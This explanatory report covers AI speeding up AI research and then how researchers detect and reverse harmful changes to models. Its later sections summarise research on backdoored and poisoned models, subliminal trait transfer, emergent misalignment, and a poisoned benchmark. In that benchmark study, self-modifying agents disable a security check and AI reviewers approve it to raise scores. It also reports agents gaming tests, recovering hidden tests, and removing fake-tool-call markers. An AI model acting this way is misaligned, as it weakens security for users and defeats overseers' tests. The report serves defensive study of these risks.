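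Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

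### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's contribution rather than more compute or other resources.

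Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

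In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast rather than a second measurement confirming METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration had already crossed the threshold. The published estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two.

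### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, provides a smaller but much cleaner measurement. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of earlier versions, but it rewrites other software instead of its own.

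One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on Google's chips during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve wrote better rules for choosing the tile size than engineers had, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

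Gemini models helped to make the training of later Gemini models cheaper, which is a clear case of a system improving its own production. The result is easy to trust because a kernel's speed and correctness can be tested directly. But the saving was small. For a 23% speed-up to save only 1% of the total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that 5%.

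### How an unautomated step limits the total

The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and that AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 28 days, so it is 100/28, or about 3.6, times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is

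1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computing. If p is 80%, the total speedup can't exceed fivefold, however fast the automated part becomes. Anthropic's 80% figure for code can't be used as p, because p is a share of working time.

The obvious reply is that the remaining steps may be automated too.

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Total speed-up |
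|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10 |

Automating the final 5% of the work raises the overall speedup from 6.9 times to 10 times, a larger gain than going from 80% to 90% automation. If agents learned to review code reliably, Anthropic's bottleneck would move from code review to another step.

The formula also assumes that each project needs the same steps in the same amounts, so its limit applies only to a fixed way of working. Researchers can adapt by doing more of the steps that have become easy. If writing code takes almost no effort, a researcher might write a careful simulation first and then run two large experiments instead of five.

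### Whether the gains will compound

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could keep accelerating. Suppose a certain amount of progress used to take twelve months and now takes six. If each further step of that size doubles the speed again, the next step takes three months, the one after that takes one and a half, and all future steps together fit within six months. If the speed stays at double the original, each future step takes six months. METR's main estimate compares two periods, so it is consistent with both scenarios.

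Cotra argues for compounding by working backwards from the measured acceleration. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If methods used to supply 60% of progress and training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast for the rate of progress to double, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2. Improving methods requires both research labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute stays the same, the labour must become about seven times as effective (2.7² ≈ 7).

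Cotra's own range is four to nine, and she raises the estimate to roughly ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. She argues that if AI has already had so large an effect on labour, better models should soon have a larger one, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In the same model, quadrupling the rate of progress would require methods to improve six times as fast and labour to become 36 times as effective, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. For progress to compound, AI would have to get better at research faster than these requirements grow.

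Self-reports are also weak support for such large numbers. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, that respondent valued the agents as equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The two companies asked different questions, and a faster researcher isn't the same as a larger team, but a person who really worked twelve times faster should be willing to give up far more than 40% of their colleagues.

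An agent can write a training script in minutes, but the training run may still take weeks. If agents produce ten times as many ideas and the number of chips stays the same, each idea gets a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and it already seems scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

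Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the objection, because METR saw internal data that critics haven't seen. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers can see only the conclusion.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, argued in an interview for *Der Spiegel* that AI systems are weak at judging their results. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, quotes him as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". A system that can't tell whether its new version is better may stall after one round. Yang also argued that people still choose which part of the code the AI should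 improve.

The first of these points has held up better. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement in November, and agents do best on the tasks that are easiest to check, as they did in the post-training benchmarks. AI can also produce results faster than they can be checked. The day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Software can at least check mathematical proofs, whereas testing whether a new training method still works at a hundred times the scale requires an expensive experiment. As for choosing what to improve, Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that people's lead in ideas is already shrinking.

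Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models help to build better models but friction reduces the gain in every round. A modern training recipe has many parts that affect one another, so a change that helps a small model may do nothing in a large one or cancel out another improvement. Adding more AI agents helps less and less if they all propose similar changes and somebody has to combine the results. On this view, AI could keep progress fast for years without causing runaway acceleration.

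Lambert's account fits the experiments on agents that rewrite their own software, where gains tended to level off while the underlying model stayed fixed. It fits the laboratories less well because they also change the model. Each new model may be better at managing the complexity that held back the last one, and METR's estimate shows no slowdown so far.

Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, told *Der Spiegel* that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. Even so, in July he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. These timescales are much longer than those from the naive extrapolation of METR's figures, but he gave them before METR published its assessment.

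Measurements over the next year could help distinguish between these views. If AI-driven gains compound, Anthropic's index should keep rising faster even when the company's compute and staff grow at their usual rates. A steady rise at about twice the old rate would fit Lambert's account better. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the laboratories published results for their unreleased models and the compute behind them, which is the kind of information that Anthropic redacted.

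## Detecting and reversing harmful changes to weights, data and code

A harmful change can come from an attacker, bad training data or a system's own attempt to improve. A reviewer has to notice the change, work out what it does and undo it. A change to weights can be easy to undo even if nobody understands it, while software changes can be hard to undo even when they are easy to understand. In one experiment below, a harmful instruction that anyone could have read survived many further rounds of self-modification.

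### Finding a poisoned model from its weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the language model GPT-6 Astra could audit weights without running them. Astra received the weights of two small language models as text files and had no way to run code. One model was clean, and the other had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. It had learned from poisoned documents to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to identify the poisoned model. In other tests, it compared two low-rank adapters.

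| What Astra had to pick out | Right answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious personality | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, normal effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

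The perfect score in the first row came mostly from a side effect of the backdoor's gibberish output, not from the trigger. The gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary, including tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. Training had changed the poisoned model's weights for these tokens, while the clean model's still looked like random starting values. Astra detected the difference but misidentified the rare tokens as the trigger. A backdoor that produced ordinary words might not have left this trace.

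The model poisoned afterwards was made by training the clean model a little more, so all its weights differed slightly from the clean model's. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

Among the adapters that gave a model a personality, the harmless ones made it gloomy or made it explain things as if to a child, while the malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Astra's 23 right answers are more than guessing would produce, but they all concern the same four adapters, and Astra never worked out what the malicious ones did. It identified neither the keyword nor the behaviour in any of its 64 attempts on the backdoored adapters.

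A real audit would be harder in one respect, because Astra always had two candidates and knew that exactly one was bad. But a real auditor could use code, which helped Astra in several of the earlier weight-reading experiments, so these results are a poor guide to what an audit with proper tools could find.

### Removing an edit exactly

If software applies a low-rank edit from a separate file while the model runs, deleting the file restores the original model exactly. Zhang and Li store each edit their loop accepts in a separate file like this, along with the program that built it, so that a person can inspect or remove the edit.

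Removing an edit is less exact once it has been merged into the weights. Zhang and Li's loop rounds the merged weights to a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a weight is 1 and the edit adds 0.003, the nearest value the format can store is still 1, so the merge doesn't change the weight. Subtracting the edit later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 instead of the original 1. Keeping the original file and rebuilding from it is safer.

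People can do all of this without knowing what the edit does, but they need a reason to remove it, and the audits suggest they often won't find one by looking at the numbers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People can read training data, but the harmful part may not be visible in it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they named subliminal learning. A typical experiment works like this:

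1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. The student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

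A model with one weight, w, shows how this could happen. Suppose its score for a certain number is 2w and its score for "owl" is 3w. The student has w = 1 and the teacher has w = 1.1. Training the student to match the teacher's number score of 2.2 raises the student's w to 1.1, which also raises its score for "owl" from 3 to 3.3. In an unrelated model, the two scores might not share a weight, so the same training might not change its score for "owl".

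Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. One small enough gradient descent step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction rather than changed weights, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

The shared origin seems to matter in practice too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats, and 1.2% afterward. A model that trains on its own output, as in SEAL, always shares its teacher's origin. A successor trained from scratch should be less exposed to this kind of transfer.

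*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the basic effect in Qwen and Gemma models. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers about politicians after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, compared with about 0.06% after training on an ordinary model's numbers. But Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

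Inspecting the numbers would hardly have helped. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists. Given a random pair, one of each, it ranked them correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why a small update can carry a hidden trait

Researchers disagreed about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attributed that result to using the same learning rate for every rank, although small adapters need a higher one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly.

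After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model with a rank-one adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly, so the effect isn't limited to adapters.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a large update can memorise individual lists, whereas a small one has to be a simple change that fits them all, and that change may happen to include the preference. This is still a hypothesis, but the measurements alone show that limiting the size of an update doesn't reliably keep unwanted traits out.

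A test can also miss a trait that is present. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but 12.9% of the time when tested without one.

Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none that contained a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game. The student tried to cheat in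 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers alone, so a developer who collects only another model's text should face a lower risk. But in a separate experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher's ordinary text answers were enough to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

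### Finding a hidden trait by comparing updates

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) develop a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each data set. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while a skill should matter much more for some tasks than for others.

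For each direction in the space of weights, the method in effect divides the average change by its variance. This made-up example has one direction for a trait and one for a skill:

| Direction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 8 | 0.375 |

The skill has the larger average, but the trait stands out clearly in the last column.

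Tests of this method used Qwen2.5-7B, with animal preferences and ten tasks. Removing the identified direction from an adapter eliminated the preference with little effect on the task. Moving the weights far along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could let an auditor identify the trait.

The method always returns a direction, even when there is no harmful trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs varied data from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues used only one model and small adapters, and they didn't test backdoors, which might not affect every task equally.

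### Broad harm from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A reviewer of the training data could have seen that the code was insecure but would have had little reason to expect threats of violence from the model.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

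They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained each of 12 open models twice, with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Size may therefore be a risk factor, although two models are weak evidence for a threshold.

The harm usually appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. A developer who saves copies during training can often go back to one from before the harm appeared. But these earlier copies passed only the tests that the researchers ran, and they had still learned to write insecure code.

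The measurements are also fragile. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on their best-known questions, which they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on a larger set they had fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate for identical answers can shift substantially with the judge or the cut-off. The paper also notes that earlier work had produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, so keeping an edit small doesn't prevent this problem either.

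Treating a model may hide harmful behavior instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. The methods reduced the harmful behavior, but what remained appeared only after certain triggers, including some innocent prompts.

An agent that trains its own successor could make it broadly misaligned even without insecure code in the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which training on examples of test-gaming also caused broader misalignment, though the effect was weak or absent in the smaller models. Several agents in PostTrainBench gamed their tests, so a system that trains on records of its own successful runs would need to remove the gamed ones first.

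### Poisoned documents in a large data set

An attacker who wants a particular backdoor can write the training documents for it. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as data sets grow. If the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, the attack would become harder with larger data sets.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 100 documents. Those would be one in 100,000 documents in a data set of 10 million, but one in 100 million in a data set of 10 billion. A reviewer who read a random sample of a million documents from the larger set would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

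Automatic filters can search all the data, but only for patterns they were built to detect. A document that pairs a strange keyword with gibberish is easy to recognize as suspicious once someone finds it, but a list of numbers from a teacher model with a hidden trait isn't, because no single list is harmful. In both cases, deleting the documents after training doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

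### Thompson's compiler

Software is the easiest of the three to read, but in a 1984 lecture Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that reading the source code isn't always enough. His attack targets a compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker also makes it recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new compiler it builds.
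3. The attacker installs this compiler and restores the original, clean source code.

The source code of both programs now looks clean. If a suspicious user recompiles the compiler, the infected version does the compiling and puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed checking a suspect compiler by building its source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to build the source again. If the final file differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong.

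An AI model that writes training data or code for its successor could pass on hidden changes, as Thompson's compiler did. But Wheeler's check depends on identical source code producing identical files, and training can produce different weights from the same data. A developer who trained a second successor with help from an unrelated model therefore couldn't expect the two successors' weights to match exactly.

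### A poisoned benchmark for self-modifying agents

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested a similar attack on coding agents that rewrite their own software. The attacker supplies only the benchmark that the agent uses to improve itself, and can't directly change the agent or its model. The benchmark's tasks look ordinary, but an agent can pass them only by switching off a standard security check on web connections.

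They tried this on Hyperagents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and a modified Darwin Gödel Machine. They then gave the evolved agents new tasks that offered no reason to switch off the check. The table shows how many solutions still switched it off.

| Agent and model | After the poisoned benchmark | After a clean version |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not tested |
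| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | Not tested |

SICA and Hyperagents added instructions to their own prompts to disable the check. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that produced the insecure code. With gpt-oss-120b, it wrote such a tool in one of two runs but never used the tool.

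The attack didn't work in early trials on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents are instructed to make only general improvements. They never wrote a tool of the kind the attack needs, so Roesner and Kohno had to change that instruction, which a real attacker couldn't do. Several other security flaws were also hard to plant. The benchmark contained only poisoned tasks, so it isn't clear whether a few hidden in a large, ordinary benchmark would have the same effect.

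Further self-modification rarely removed the flaw. The researchers let one contaminated agent from each system continue on different benchmarks, then counted how many of 30 solutions were insecure.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general test of secure coding | 27 | 30 | 30 |
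| One that penalises this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version didn't help because an agent can pass it with the check on or off, so it doesn't reward removing the bad instruction. Only the last benchmark worked, and its designers already knew the flaw. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

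Unlike Thompson's attack, this one leaves visible evidence, and an ordinary security scan would have found the disabled check. SICA has three AI reviewers for each change, but in the runs with Qwen they endorsed this one as a way to raise the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the instruction stayed.

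An agent can also become less safe without being attacked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this misevolution. The agent that removed the markers used to detect its fake tool calls is a small example. The theorems about goal preservation offer little assurance here because they assume that an agent can predict the effects of its changes.

### What the safeguards miss

Zhang and Li's hidden gate set makes it hard to tailor an edit to the test, but it contains only mathematics problems, so an edit that also made the model dishonest could pass. The wolf experiment shows that even a test for the right trait can miss that trait if it uses the wrong system prompt. Hiding a test also gives no protection if an attacker wrote it, because the test rewards the harmful change whether or not the agent can read it.

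AI systems can sometimes find tests that were meant to be hidden from them. In Roesner and Kohno's early runs of Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the tests and their model answers from the version history of the folder it was working in. Roesner and Kohno removed the history before their main experiments and reported the problem to the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed it.

Restoring a saved copy helps only if someone knows which copy is clean, and it discards every later improvement. It also doesn't recall insecure code the agent has already delivered or repair other models that have trained on the agent's output.

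Zhang and Li's limits on edit size should stop crude damage, but the subliminal-learning results show that a far smaller update can introduce an unwanted trait. The limits also apply to each round separately. Five edits to the same matrix, each at the maximum rank of 64 and 10% of the matrix's size, could have a combined rank of 320 and change the matrix by up to 61% of its original size (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A separate limit on the total distance from the original model would limit this cumulative change.

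**Human approval** works best for software, where a person can read the change. The instruction to disable a security check would probably have alarmed most programmers, although a tired reviewer with hundreds of changes to approve might miss it. Roesner and Kohno cite simulations in which even limited human supervision greatly reduced the loss of safety in self-modifying agents. Approving a file of weights means little unless the reviewer also has useful tests or a trustworthy explanation, because the file contains only numbers.

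An AI reviewer can handle more changes, but it may be subject to the same pressure to pass tests as the agent. When the researchers added a security reviewer to SICA's committee, it approved the first harmful change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. It rejected the next one, and the agent's later solutions were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that doesn't depend on the benchmark score.

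### Whether explicit edits are easier to audit

An edit that a model writes as a program is in some ways easier to audit than ordinary training. In Zhang and Li's system, the program records which matrices it changes, which answers it compared in order to find a direction, and how strongly it weakens that direction. An auditor can rerun the program to confirm that it produces the stored edit, test the model with and without the edit, and look for texts that activate the direction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the auditor has a data set and a small difference in nearly every weight, and Astra did badly in that case.

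Networks that a model writes from scratch can be even easier to understand. For example, two models translated one such network, which plays Breakout, back into code. But Astra had planned the purpose of every weight in that network, while the effect of an edit to a trained language model depends on billions of other weights that nobody planned.

The program also shows how the model calculated the edit, but not why the edit works. The stated purpose of the small Qwen model's most successful edit didn't match its effect. A dishonest model could describe a harmful edit as a way to shorten its answers, and the edit might really shorten them. A compact file can also be hard to understand, since Astra did no better than chance with backdoored adapters.

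Explicit edits are therefore easier to trace and remove than changes made by ordinary training, but there is little evidence yet that they are easier to understand. A direct test would be to plant the same harmful behaviour in some models by fine-tuning and in others by an explicit edit, then give auditors equal time to find and describe it.
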